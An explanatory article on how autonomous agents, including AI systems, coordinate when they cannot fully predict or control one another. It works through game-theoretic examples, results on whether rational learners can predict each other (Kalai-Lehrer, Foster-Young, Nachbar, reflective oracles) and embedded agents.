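# How autonomous agents coordinate when they cannot fully predict or control one another

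## Agents whose outcomes depend on one another

Autonomous agents coordinate when they fit their choices together, though none can give the others orders or know exactly what they will do. An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue its own objective, such as a person, a firm, a learning program or an AI system. Drivers coordinate on the road, firms on technical standards, and governments on trade and disarmament. Biologists, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have all studied how agents coordinate, and much of their shared vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

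In game theory, a game consists of agents, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each agent in every outcome. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for an agent by its own standard. Because these standards differ, two agents who each get a payoff of 3 are not necessarily equally well off; standard theory includes no such comparisons, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. A strategy is a rule for what an agent does after every possible history, and it may assign probabilities to different actions. When two agents choose once and simultaneously, there is no history, so the simplest strategies are single actions.

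An agent's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest expected payoff (the probability-weighted average), given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication. An equilibrium need not be fair, good for anyone, or likely to come about.

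### Three small games

Two drivers meet on a narrow road in a country without traffic law. Each can keep left or keep right. If both choose the same rule, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. If they choose differently, they collide and each gets −10. Each driver's best response is to match the other, so the game has two good equilibria, one where both keep left and one where both keep right. It also has a bad equilibrium, in which both drivers choose by tossing a coin, crash half the time and average −4.5. Neither driver can improve on this alone, because left and right are equally likely to cause a crash when the other driver tosses a coin.

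These drivers want the same thing, but they can crash even if both are perfectly rational, because one may act on the "left" equilibrium while the other acts on the "right" one. Nash used the same payoffs in an abstract example and classed the game as unsolvable because strategies taken from different equilibria do not combine to form an equilibrium. Something outside the payoffs has to lead both drivers to expect the same equilibrium.

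The prisoner's dilemma is hard in another way. Its name comes from a story in which the police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each agent can cooperate (in the story, stay silent) or defect (inform). In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the agent whose actions label the rows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
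|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting yields 5 instead of 3, and if the other defects, defecting yields 1 instead of 0. Defecting is therefore the best response whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Better forecasts would not change this, because an agent that knew for certain that the other would cooperate would still gain by defecting.

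This can change in a repeated game, where the same agents play the same game many times and can react to what happened before. Suppose one agent cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. An opponent that defects at once gets 5, then at most 1 in every later round, while an opponent that keeps cooperating gets 3 each time. The defector can have at most 6 after two rounds and 7 after three, compared with 6 and 9 for the cooperator. If the chance of another round is always at least one half, cooperating is a best response to this strategy. But constant defection by both agents is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so, like the drivers, the agents now have several equilibria and no guarantee of arriving at the same one.

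Repetition also increases the number of possible strategies. A full strategy for three rounds of the dilemma specifies an opening action, an action for each of the 4 possible results of round one, and an action for each of the 16 possible results of the first two rounds together. That makes 21 choices between two actions, which gives slightly more than two million strategies, not counting randomised ones.

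Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict. Two players, Even and Odd, each lay down a coin at the same moment. If the coins match, Even wins 1 from Odd; if they differ, Odd wins 1 from Even. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so no pair of definite actions is an equilibrium. An equilibrium requires mixed strategies, in which players choose among actions at random with set probabilities. If Odd shows heads with probability *q*, heads earns Even 2*q* − 1 on average, and tails earns 1 − 2*q*. If *q* is 0.6, Even can show heads every time and win an average of 0.2 a round. Both options earn zero only when *q* is 0.5, which leaves Even nothing to exploit. The same reasoning applies to Odd, so the game has a single equilibrium, in which both play 50:50 and average zero. Each player gains by predicting the other and loses by being predictable. People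 are not very good at being unpredictable. They switch between heads and tails too often, so an attentive opponent can predict the next coin correctly more than half the time.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium if agents can use mixed strategies. The proof starts from any set of strategies and shifts each agent's probabilities towards the actions that would have earned it more than its present average. Because this adjustment is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged. Any such set is an equilibrium, since no agent has a better action to shift towards. Nash's theorem does not provide a way for real agents to find an equilibrium, or show which one to expect if there are several.

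### Between full prediction and full control

An agent has full prediction of another when it knows the other's strategy exactly, including the probability of every action after every history. It has full control when it can choose the other's actions. In the road game, a driver with full prediction would know which side to choose. In matching pennies, full prediction doesn't help a player whose opponent plays 50:50, because Even can know Odd's strategy exactly and still not know whether Odd will play heads or tails next. Full control would make all three games trivial for the agent that had it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that agent could defect, make the other cooperate, and get 5 every time.

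Agents can seldom fully predict or control one another. Each agent's forecast has to account for the other's forecast of it, and theorists have proved that even rational agents cannot always learn to predict one another. But each agent usually has a partly correct forecast of the other and some influence over what the other stands to gain.

Animals coordinate using forecasts of this kind. In *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues looked to animal behaviour for ways to keep order among software agents. They drew on the biologist W. J. Smith's work on displays, the calls and postures by which an animal signals what it may do next. Geese, for example, toss their heads before they move off. A display is only a probabilistic clue, of varying strength, but it comes before the act, so others have time to join in or get out of the way. A car's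 turn signal also gives advance notice. A brake light is less helpful because it comes on only when the driver is already braking.

How accurate a forecast must be depends on the stakes. A driver who is 90 per cent sure that the other will keep left expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 from keeping left, and would do better to stay at home for a payoff of 0. Driving is worthwhile only if the forecast is right more than ten times in eleven. In matching pennies, a player whose forecasts are right six times in ten already makes a profit on average.

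Partial control is the power to change another agent's payoff or behaviour without being able to choose its actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent has a lot of partial control over the other. By defecting instead of cooperating, an agent cuts the other's payoff from 3 to 0 if the other cooperates, and from 5 to 1 if the other defects. The other agent's own choice changes its payoff by only 1 or 2 points, so each agent's payoff depends more on what the other does than on what it does itself.

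*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives a milder example, in which a car needs to cross several busy lanes. Another driver could make room, but may be willing to do so only if the first car commits to moving along and not staying in the lane. The second driver's choice affects what the first driver can achieve, but the first driver still controls their own car.

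### Why another agent is unlike the weather

A farmer who brings in the hay because he expects rain does not change the chance of rain. Decision theory, the study of one agent's choices under uncertainty, treats all outcomes this way, as what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "moves of nature". The standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, do the same. They assume that the probabilities of an action's results in a given situation stay constant over time.

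When several agents learn at once, each agent's best strategy can change as the others learn. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), a review of reinforcement learning with many agents, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If one agent always plays rock, the other should always play paper. But the first agent is learning too, and as it moves away from rock, paper stops being the best choice, even though the rules haven't changed. Researchers call this the moving target problem. Neither agent can look up the other's strategy or rewards.

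Weather also changes, and a farmer's old records may mislead in a new climate. In a group of learners, though, the change comes from the structured learning of the other agents, not from random noise that a simple statistical model could approximate, according to *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of the field. Against a bent coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, Even could show heads for ever and collect an average of 0.2 a round. The earlier Odd, who shows heads just as often, can notice that it is losing because of Even's success and switch to tails. Even then loses 1 every round until it changes in turn.

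Adaptation can help, too. On the narrow road, a driver who sees the other drifting left will also move left, and each driver's guess about the other comes true because both acted on it. Either way, an agent has to consider how its own actions will change the behavior it is trying to predict. Gal and Grosz (2022) explain in *Multi-Agent Systems* that early designs for AI agents did not account for this because they treated people and other programs as part of the environment. Later designs represent them as actors with their own beliefs and decisions. Treating others as part of the environment probably does little harm when they do not adapt, or adapt much more slowly than the agent learns.

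### Coordination, cooperation and control

Agents coordinate when their actions fit together. They cooperate when they give something up or take a risk to produce a mutual benefit. Two drivers who both keep left coordinate, but neither gives anything up. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates gets 2 points fewer than it would by defecting if the other agent cooperates, and gets 0 if the other agent defects.

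Cooperating can be risky even when neither agent would gain by letting the other down. In the stag hunt, a standard example, two hunters who have lost sight of each other must each decide whether to keep hunting a deer, which takes both of them, or settle for a hare. A shared deer is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who pursues the deer alone gets nothing. The deer is therefore the better bet only for a hunter who thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to stay with the plan. In Smith's account of animals, as quoted by Feltovich and colleagues, the partners need not gain equally, but each must do better on average than by staying out. This condition applies well beyond biology.

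Writers define cooperation differently. Dafoe and colleagues count any joint improvement in welfare as cooperation, which includes the drivers' case. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls games where everyone shares one goal "mere coordination" and treats them as particularly easy, in contrast to most real interactions, which mix common and conflicting interests. Even these easier games can go wrong, since two drivers with identical goals can still collide.

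Control differs from both because it concerns who determines an action, not who benefits. A robber with a gun has control over a victim, and their actions fit together when the victim hands over the wallet, but nobody would call it cooperation. Still, Dafoe and colleagues warn that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones. An agent that can make its promises believable can often make its threats believable too.

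### One designer or many owners

A company that programs every robot in a warehouse has a different problem from any of these agents. It can give all the robots one objective, inspect their strategies and rewrite those that clash. The work may still be difficult. If each robot has 10 possible actions, *N* robots have 10^*N* combinations. A shared reward can also reinforce the wrong behavior. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe an agent that walks away from a resource just as another agent collects one elsewhere. The whole team gets the reward, so the first agent learns to walk away. These are problems of computation and training, not of conflicting interests. A self-driving car does face conflicting interests because, as Gal and Grosz point out, it shares no overall destination with the drivers and pedestrians around it, and they do not make a team. A public authority can write rules for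 all of them, but the agents then decide whether to obey.

AI systems increasingly operate in settings where their outcomes depend on one another. In *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which cars from several manufacturers share roads, and energy systems belonging to utilities and their customers jointly run a power grid. They consider it impractical to design the coordination in advance when different parties build and deploy the agents independently. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI agents already deal with one another on behalf of users whose interests differ, for instance in financial trading, but developers do not yet train agents built on language models to handle competitors or adversaries. *Risks and Controls for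 Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, states that in open environments no central party has the standing to issue identities to all agents, shut them down across deployments or set rules for the whole population. Agents in such environments may still develop informal patterns of behaviour, which become hard to change once enough agents follow them, even if they do not suit the people the agents act for.

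## Whether rational agents can learn to predict each other

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn from what the others have done, but how well they predict one another depends partly on their initial beliefs. A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy that another agent might be using. After every round, it raises the probability of the strategies that made the observed action likely and lowers the probability of the rest. Kalai and Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that such agents come to predict the future of an infinitely repeated game accurately if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others really use. If each agent also knows its own payoffs and maximises its expected payoff, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, even if the agents don't know one another's payoffs.

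### Beliefs that contain a grain of truth

Beliefs are compatible in this sense if they contain a grain of truth, meaning that each agent's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Suppose that in matching pennies, Even gives a one-in-a-million chance to the fixed pattern that Odd is in fact following. Even's forecasts are an average over all the strategies Even considers possible, so the probability they give to the whole series of coins Odd shows never falls below one in a million. Whenever Even gives Odd's next coin a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole series at least halves. Twenty halvings would take it below one in a million, so Even can be that wrong at most 19 times, however long the game lasts. With a prior of one in a billion, the limit rises only to 29.

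*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version, which also covers opponents who randomise. The agent's total forecasting loss is at most proportional to the logarithm of one over the prior probability the agent gave to the truth. The opponent's behaviour can change over time, because a strategy can include learning and changes of mind, so a Bayesian agent with a grain of truth copes with the moving target problem.

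However, the agents learn to predict only the play that actually occurs. If two agents always cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, neither learns what the other would have done after a defection.

The condition also holds in a simple prisoner's dilemma example that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) takes from Kalai and Lehrer. Each agent believes that the other plans to start defecting in some particular round, or never, and that the other will defect for ever once either of them has defected. Suppose an agent is sure that the other plans to start defecting in round ten. If it cares enough about later rounds, its best response is to cooperate through round eight and defect from round nine. That strategy has the same form as the ones it expects from the other agent. Whatever probabilities the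 two agents initially assign to these strategies, each has a best response that the other's prior includes.

### Why best replies escape the set

This family of strategies is very small, and it suits one known game. In matching pennies, an equally natural family fails. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and considers every value between 0 and 1 possible. After almost any history, Even's estimate of Odd's probability is a little above or a little below the point at which heads and tails are equally good, so Even shows one side for certain. As the estimate moves, that side is heads in some rounds and tails in others. No coin with a fixed probability would behave this way, and Odd's prior assigned the behaviour no probability. Both players therefore keep forecasting a mixed strategy, although neither is playing one. *On the Impossibility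 of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) uses this example to show how easily a sensible prior misses the truth.

Adding Even's real strategy to Odd's prior can start an endless regress, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. Odd's forecasts change, so Odd's best response may change too, and that new response must then be added to Even's prior. This changes Even's best response, and so on. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Finding such a set that is also rich enough to be interesting is called the grain of truth problem.

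Even the broadest possible prior may leave out the strategy that the other agent uses. No prior can give positive probability to every strategy in an infinitely repeated game, because there are uncountably many (too many to put even in an endless list). Computer programs can be listed, so a prior can cover every strategy that a program could carry out. But the best response to such a prior may not be something a program can carry out. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, has this problem. It considers every environment that a program could generate, gives simple ones more weight and plans perfectly. No program can do all that exactly, so an environment that contains a second AIXI lies outside the first one's beliefs.

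### Foster and Young's premises

Foster and Young asked whether any way of learning could avoid the difficulty. They did not restrict the agents' priors, their learning rules or how far ahead they look, and did not require the agents to be Bayesian. Their result depends on four other premises.

Foster and Young start from an ordinary game such as matching pennies and add a small random number to every payoff. They draw each number once, before play begins, from a continuous distribution, such as a uniform one between −0.01 and 0.01, so every exact value has probability zero. All the agents know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs.

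After each round, every agent sees all the actions taken, and this is the only way agents learn about one another. Even's forecast of Odd can therefore depend on past play and Even's initial beliefs, but not on Odd's private payoffs.

Each agent follows a strategy with the highest expected payoff given its forecasts, however small the advantage over the alternatives. An agent that cares only about the current round will choose randomly between heads and tails only if it expects exactly the same payoff from each.

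The fourth premise defines successful prediction. Foster and Young compare an agent's forecast with the probabilities the opponent uses, not with the action they happen to produce. They square the error in each round and average the squares over all rounds so far. An agent learns to predict if this mean-square error goes to zero. Bad forecasts in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would not prevent this, because those rounds become increasingly rare.

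### Ten rounds of matching pennies

In Foster and Young's example, the players play for snacks. If both show heads, Odd buys Even an ice-cream cone, and if both show tails, Odd buys Even a milkshake. If Even shows heads and Odd tails, Even buys Odd a cola. If Even shows tails and Odd heads, Even buys Odd a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes any of these things. For the moment, both care only about the current round. They have played ten times:

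| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Even** | H | T | T | H | H | H | T | H | T | H |
| **Odd** | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H |

Odd has alternated, so Even might forecast tails for round eleven and show tails to match. But if Odd also forecasts well, Odd will expect tails and show heads, and Even's forecast will be wrong. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium here, so both can forecast well only if at least one of them intends to randomise and the other expects it.

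Suppose it is Odd who randomises, and that the history leads Odd to forecast heads from Even with probability .127. If Odd shows heads, there is a .127 chance of having to buy the cone and a .873 chance of eating chips. If Odd shows tails, there is a .127 chance of a cola and a .873 chance of having to buy the milkshake. Writing *u* for Odd's payoff, Odd randomises only if

.127 *u*(buy cone) + .873 *u*(eat chips) = .127 *u*(drink cola) + .873 *u*(buy shake).

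Suppose a cola is worth 5 to Odd and buying a cone costs Odd 2, a difference of 7. The two sides are then equal only if the difference between eating chips and buying a shake is 7 × .127/.873, or about 1.0183. Odd shows heads for certain if that difference is 1.02, and tails for certain if it is 1.01.

Ten rounds can go in 4^10 ways, a little over a million, so Odd has at most that many possible forecasts for round eleven. Each forecast would leave Odd indifferent only if Odd's payoffs satisfied a particular exact relation, and payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution have probability zero of satisfying any of these relations. The same is true in every other round and for Even as well, so with probability one neither player is ever indifferent, and in every round at least one of them forecasts badly.

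### From one round to many

J. S. Jordan had already used this kind of argument in 1993 to show that short-sighted players cannot learn mixed equilibria. Agents who look ahead are harder to analyse because they may reward and punish each other without randomising, and such behaviour could be predictable at least some of the time. To cover these agents, Foster and Young assume that both players forecast well and work out the consequences.

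The perturbed game is still almost zero-sum, so if both players predict correctly, one player's expected gain is roughly the other's expected loss. Each can get roughly zero by tossing a fair coin in every round, so neither will accept much less, and therefore neither can expect much more. If Even were almost certain to show heads in the next round, Odd would foresee it, show tails and win clearly more than zero, which contradicts this. So both players must be randomising, and by the same reasoning they must keep randomising for many rounds in a row.

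A player who randomises throughout those rounds must be indifferent between always showing heads and always showing tails during them. If the stretch is long enough, the difference in value between the two plans rises steadily with the player's average payoff from heads. With the other payoffs held fixed, at most one value of that average makes the difference zero, and the random draw again has zero probability of producing it.

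The theorem applies to any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. If the perturbations are small enough and the four premises hold, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

Foster and Young add a corollary for all finite games, in which the perturbations follow a normal distribution and so can be arbitrarily large. Failure then has a positive probability whatever the original game, because a large enough perturbation can turn it into a game like matching pennies. That probability may be tiny, so the corollary is much weaker than the theorem. In the narrow-road game, for example, small perturbations do no harm, because a driver who expects the other to keep left gains 11 points by keeping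 left too. If both drivers expect "left", both predictions are correct, and neither driver has to be indifferent between left and right.

### What an observer can still see

The theorem concerns the players' own forecasts, so someone who only counts the coins may still find a regular pattern. Under a simple learning rule called fictitious play, each player uses the share of heads the other has shown so far as the forecast for the next round, and plays a best response to it. In matching pennies, the long-run shares converge to the equilibrium of half heads and half tails. Nash suggested in his 1950 dissertation that an equilibrium could describe average behaviour of this kind. Yet in nearly every round each player shows a definite side while the other forecasts about 50:50. The forecast is off by about a half each time, so the mean-square error stays near a quarter instead of approaching zero.

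This test is demanding because Odd's next move depends on tastes that Even cannot see. Even can at best average over all the Odds who might have produced the history so far. Foster and Young consider these forecasts, which economists call rational expectations, a candidate for the best possible beliefs. The forecasts can be right about the whole group of possible opponents and still wrong about almost every member of it. That may be enough for an insurer, who deals with thousands of people at once, but Even has to play against one particular Odd.

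Kalai and Lehrer derived a corollary of their theorem that seems to contradict this. Agents who are unsure of one another's payoffs, and who play an equilibrium that accounts for this uncertainty, will eventually play as if they had known the payoffs all along. The corollary, like the theorem, depends on beliefs that are compatible with the truth. When payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, an agent's prior can assign zero probability to the opponent's exact strategy, in which case the prior contains no grain of truth.

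### Nachbar's four conditions

The economist John Nachbar had found a conflict between prediction and optimisation before Foster and Young, in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), and returned to it in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005). Random payoffs play no part in Nachbar's argument, which concerns the set of strategies that the agents consider and choose from. As Wyeth and colleagues state the result, no set can satisfy all of these conditions:

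- Learnability: each agent learns to predict the other agents' actions.
- Caution and symmetry: if a strategy is in the set, so are simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with the names of the actions swapped.
- Purity: for every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
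- Consistency: each agent always has a strategy in the set that is a best response, or very nearly one.

The result holds for repeated games that meet two conditions. First, no agent has an action that is at least as good as its other actions whatever the other agents do. Second, the most an agent can guarantee itself without randomizing is less than the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. Matching pennies qualifies because a player who doesn't randomize may lose 1, while an opponent who plays 50:50 can hold the player only to zero.

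The conditions conflict in that game. By consistency and purity, the set contains a nearly best strategy for Even that involves no randomness. Swapping heads and tails in that strategy gives Odd a strategy that always shows the opposite of Even's coin, and by symmetry it is also in the set. If Odd uses it, Even loses every round. But by learnability, Even eventually predicts Odd's coins almost perfectly and could win by matching them, so Even's strategy was not nearly best.

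Each condition looks reasonable on its own. Without symmetry, for example, Even would have to believe that Odd might use a certain rule but could not use the same rule with heads and tails exchanged. Purity is the least natural of the four, and the best-known solution to the grain of truth problem drops it.

### How a reflective oracle works

If Even's program predicts Odd's by simulating it, and Odd's does the same with Even's, neither ever finishes. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives programs answers they could not compute themselves. A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program, an input and a threshold. For example, a query could test whether Odd's program, given the history so far, shows heads with a probability above 0.3.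 The oracle returns "yes" if the probability is above the threshold and "no" if it is below. If the two are equal, the answer may be random. The oracle is called reflective because the programs in the queries may consult it too.

Random answers let the oracle avoid contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself shows heads with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returned "yes", the program would always show tails, and if it always returned "no", the program would always show heads, so either answer would be false. To be consistent, the oracle must return each answer half the time. The program then shows heads with a probability of exactly one half, which is the only case in which a random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point argument to prove that an oracle can be consistent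 in this way about all programs at once.

A program can repeat the query with different thresholds to find another program's probabilities without running it. If the answer for one half is "yes", the first program tries three quarters, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to a range about one thousandth wide.

Some programs never finish, so they never choose an action. The oracle assigns their missing probability to the available actions, which makes every program a complete strategy. One can then list all the programs that use the oracle and give each a positive weight.

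### A set that contains its own best replies

This list includes every strategy that an ordinary program could carry out. Wyeth and colleagues show that it also contains best responses to beliefs about the strategies in it. Their argument begins with the agent's prior, which averages its forecasts over all the strategies in the list. This average behaves like a single strategy, and a program with the oracle can carry out a version of it that still gives weight to every strategy in the list. The agent can therefore calculate with its own beliefs.

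Next, the agent needs to calculate the value of each action, assuming it plays as well as possible afterwards. It can do this to any precision, because rounds in the distant future add very little to the value. The remaining difficulty is that two actions may tie. If heads and tails have exactly the same value, no finite calculation will confirm it, and a program that keeps calculating until it finds the better one could run for ever.

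The agent can resolve this difficulty with one more query. It scales *V*(heads) and *V*(tails) to lie between 0 and 1, and builds an auxiliary program that outputs "heads" with probability ½(1 + *V*(heads) − *V*(tails)), which is above one half exactly when heads is the better action. The agent then asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and shows heads if the answer is "yes" and tails if it is "no". In a tie, the oracle may answer randomly, but then both actions are equally good. This whole procedure is a program that uses the oracle, so the agent's best response was already in the list.

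Because the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, and play comes close to an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a very small amount by changing its strategy. In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability. This happens because they reach ties between the two options, which the oracle's random answers then break, and not because any rule requires them to randomise.

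Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to agents who do not know the game, or even that other agents exist. Ordinary Bayesian agents can get stuck here because they may think trying anything new is too dangerous. The agents instead use Thompson sampling, which means each one picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The probability that each agent is playing a nearly best response then approaches one.

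### How the construction escapes the two impossibility results

Nachbar's purity condition fails in this set. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, in round *t*, uses the oracle to look up what program number *t* would do, then does something else. Every deterministic program is somewhere in the list, and in the round matching its number it takes an action that this strategy never takes in that round. So the set contains a randomising strategy that no deterministic strategy in the set can stand in for. The argument about the swapped strategy then no longer works. Even's best response may now depend on random answers from the oracle. Odd can send the oracle the same query but gets a separate random answer, so cannot reliably show the opposite of Even's coin.

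Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply to the games of Wyeth and colleagues because its payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution. Wyeth and colleagues' set is countable, meaning its members can be listed, and the payoffs in their games must be numbers a program can calculate. There are only countably many such numbers, so a continuous draw has probability zero of producing any of them. Foster and Young's result for "almost all payoffs" therefore doesn't cover any of these games, and both results can be true.

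Restricting payoffs to a countable set loses little, because real software works with numbers of limited precision. The restriction only makes exact ties possible, and the oracle produces them. It assigns the probability left over from programs that never finish, which gives it enough influence on the agents' forecasts to make two actions exactly equal in value, so a forecast such as .127 no longer has to match Odd's payoffs by luck.

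### The price of a shared oracle

Every agent has to use the same oracle, and there are many possible ones. The choice matters even in a game as easy as the narrow road. Suppose each driver's program looks for the best response to the other's. An oracle could consistently report that both keep left, that both keep right or that both toss a coin. Drivers who share an oracle that reports "left" will pass safely, but if one driver's oracle reports "left" and the other's reports "right", they will crash, even though each oracle is consistent. Sharing an oracle therefore settles in advance which equilibrium to expect.

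Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for people. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It seems least reasonable for agents that rival companies build separately.

The oracle is also impossible to build exactly. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that approach the right answer, but with no indication of how close they are. An agent with a deadline therefore cannot tell whether its current estimate is accurate enough to use. Similarly, the convergence theorem guarantees that play will eventually be close to equilibrium, without bounding how long that will take. The construction proves that mutual prediction among ideal agents involves no contradiction, but it does not provide a method that real agents could use.

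### Agents that also predict themselves

All the agents so far treat their own strategy as separate from the world they are trying to predict. Meulemans and colleagues instead model embedded agents, which have beliefs about whole "universes". Each universe describes the agent's own behaviour together with everything around it, including other agents. An embedded agent therefore predicts its own next action as well as what it will observe, and its actions can serve as evidence about agents that resemble it.

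This matters in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. In standard game theory, each copy takes the other's choice as fixed and defects. Embedded agents follow evidential decision theory, which ranks each action by the outcome the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. Suppose an agent assigns probability *p* to facing a copy that will make the same choice, and otherwise expects the other agent to defect. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*p* and defecting has an expected payoff of 1, so the agent cooperates if *p* is above one third. Meulemans and colleagues find a similar threshold in a repeated version of the game. Above it, the agents converge to mutual cooperation, and below it to mutual defection.

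They also give a reason for taking such similarities seriously from the start. A universe in which two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one in which the agents have nothing in common, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives it more weight. Unlike agents that read one another's code, embedded agents have to infer the resemblance and may get it wrong. An agent that mistakes a rival for a copy will cooperate and get 0, at least until it sees what the rival does.

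Mutual cooperation between copies is still not a Nash equilibrium, but Meulemans and colleagues call it an embedded equilibrium because each strategy is a best response when one accounts for how the agents' choices depend on one another. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is rational. Under causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, only an action's effects count.

An embedded agent needs a grain of truth about itself as well as about others. Meulemans and colleagues provide this either by extending the reflective oracle or by using a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers queries about a single prediction model that the agents themselves use. The inductor ignores programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle assigns their missing probability arbitrarily. But agents using the inductor must all start from the same prior, and each can make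 only a limited number of queries per action, which limits how many steps ahead it can plan. Agents with a reflective oracle can have different priors and plan without limit.

Agents in this framework can predict well and still act badly. With a grain of truth, embedded agents converge to a subjective equilibrium, in which each plays a best response to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. This requirement rules out little in games with unknown rewards, where Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic strategies is a subjective equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent that is certain any departure from its routine would end in disaster never departs from it, so it predicts its own future perfectly without discovering that it is wrong about the alternatives.

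### Which assumptions decide the outcome

The kind of game matters most. Nachbar's result covers even the narrow-road game, because a driver who picks a side may crash and get −10, while a coin-tossing opponent can only hold the driver to an average of −4.5. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022), the economist Thomas Norman relaxed the requirements, so that agents have to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes. The impossibility then holds only in a narrower class, which Norman calls MM* games. The test for membership is to suppose that each agent picks a definite action and the others respond in their own interest. On the road, the other driver moves to the same side and the first gets 1, well above −4.5, so the game is not in the class. In matching pennies, the other player responds by winning and the first gets −1, below the average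 of 0 that a coin-tossing opponent could hold it to, so the game remains in the class.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, builds on Norman's result to study agents based on language models. Because these models do not reliably choose the best action given their beliefs, Kang assumes that they sample a guess about the opponent's strategy from their current beliefs and respond to that guess. Kang proves that play still comes close to equilibrium, but the proof avoids both known obstacles by assuming a grain of truth and excluding the MM* games. Kang also had copies of a small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, play five repeated games against each other, and the results agreed with the theory. Copies of one model can presumably predict each other more easily than independently built agents could.

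In games like matching pennies, whether players can learn to predict each other depends on whether they optimise exactly. Suppose the random draws change each payoff by at most 0.01. If both players toss fair coins and expect the other to do so, their forecasts are perfect, and each loses at most 0.01 a round compared with its best response. Players who accept that loss can predict each other indefinitely. Foster and Young's players cannot, because they pursue every advantage, however small. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* describes agents who tolerate small losses. They hold a hypothesis about the others' strategies, test it frequently against recent actions and replace it when it fails. Their own strategies only have to be nearly best responses, so they can randomise between two actions that are almost equally good.

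If the agents optimise exactly, whether they can learn to predict each other depends on where their payoffs and beliefs come from. When payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution and the agents share only the public history, at least one of them never learns to predict the others. All of them can learn if their payoffs are computable and they share a reflective oracle. Two rival trading programs with private objectives are closer to the first situation, since no such oracle is available to them. They can, however, accept slightly less than the best response, or use learning rules that earn good payoffs without forecasting the opponent's strategy.

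## Acting well on a limited model of others

Few people or programs assign a probability to every strategy another agent might use. Most rely instead on a rough idea of how others think, a tally of what others have done, or a record of which actions would have worked well. How well these methods work depends on the game, and some very crude rules have strong guarantees.

### Level-k reasoning

Level-*k* reasoning is a simple model of how far people think ahead. A level-0 agent does not consider what the others are thinking, and picks at random or takes whatever stands out. A level-1 agent plays a best response to level-0 agents. In general, a level-*k* agent believes everyone else is at level *k* − 1 and plays a best response to what such agents would do. Each agent above level 0 assumes that it thinks exactly one step further than the rest, which can't be true of all of them.

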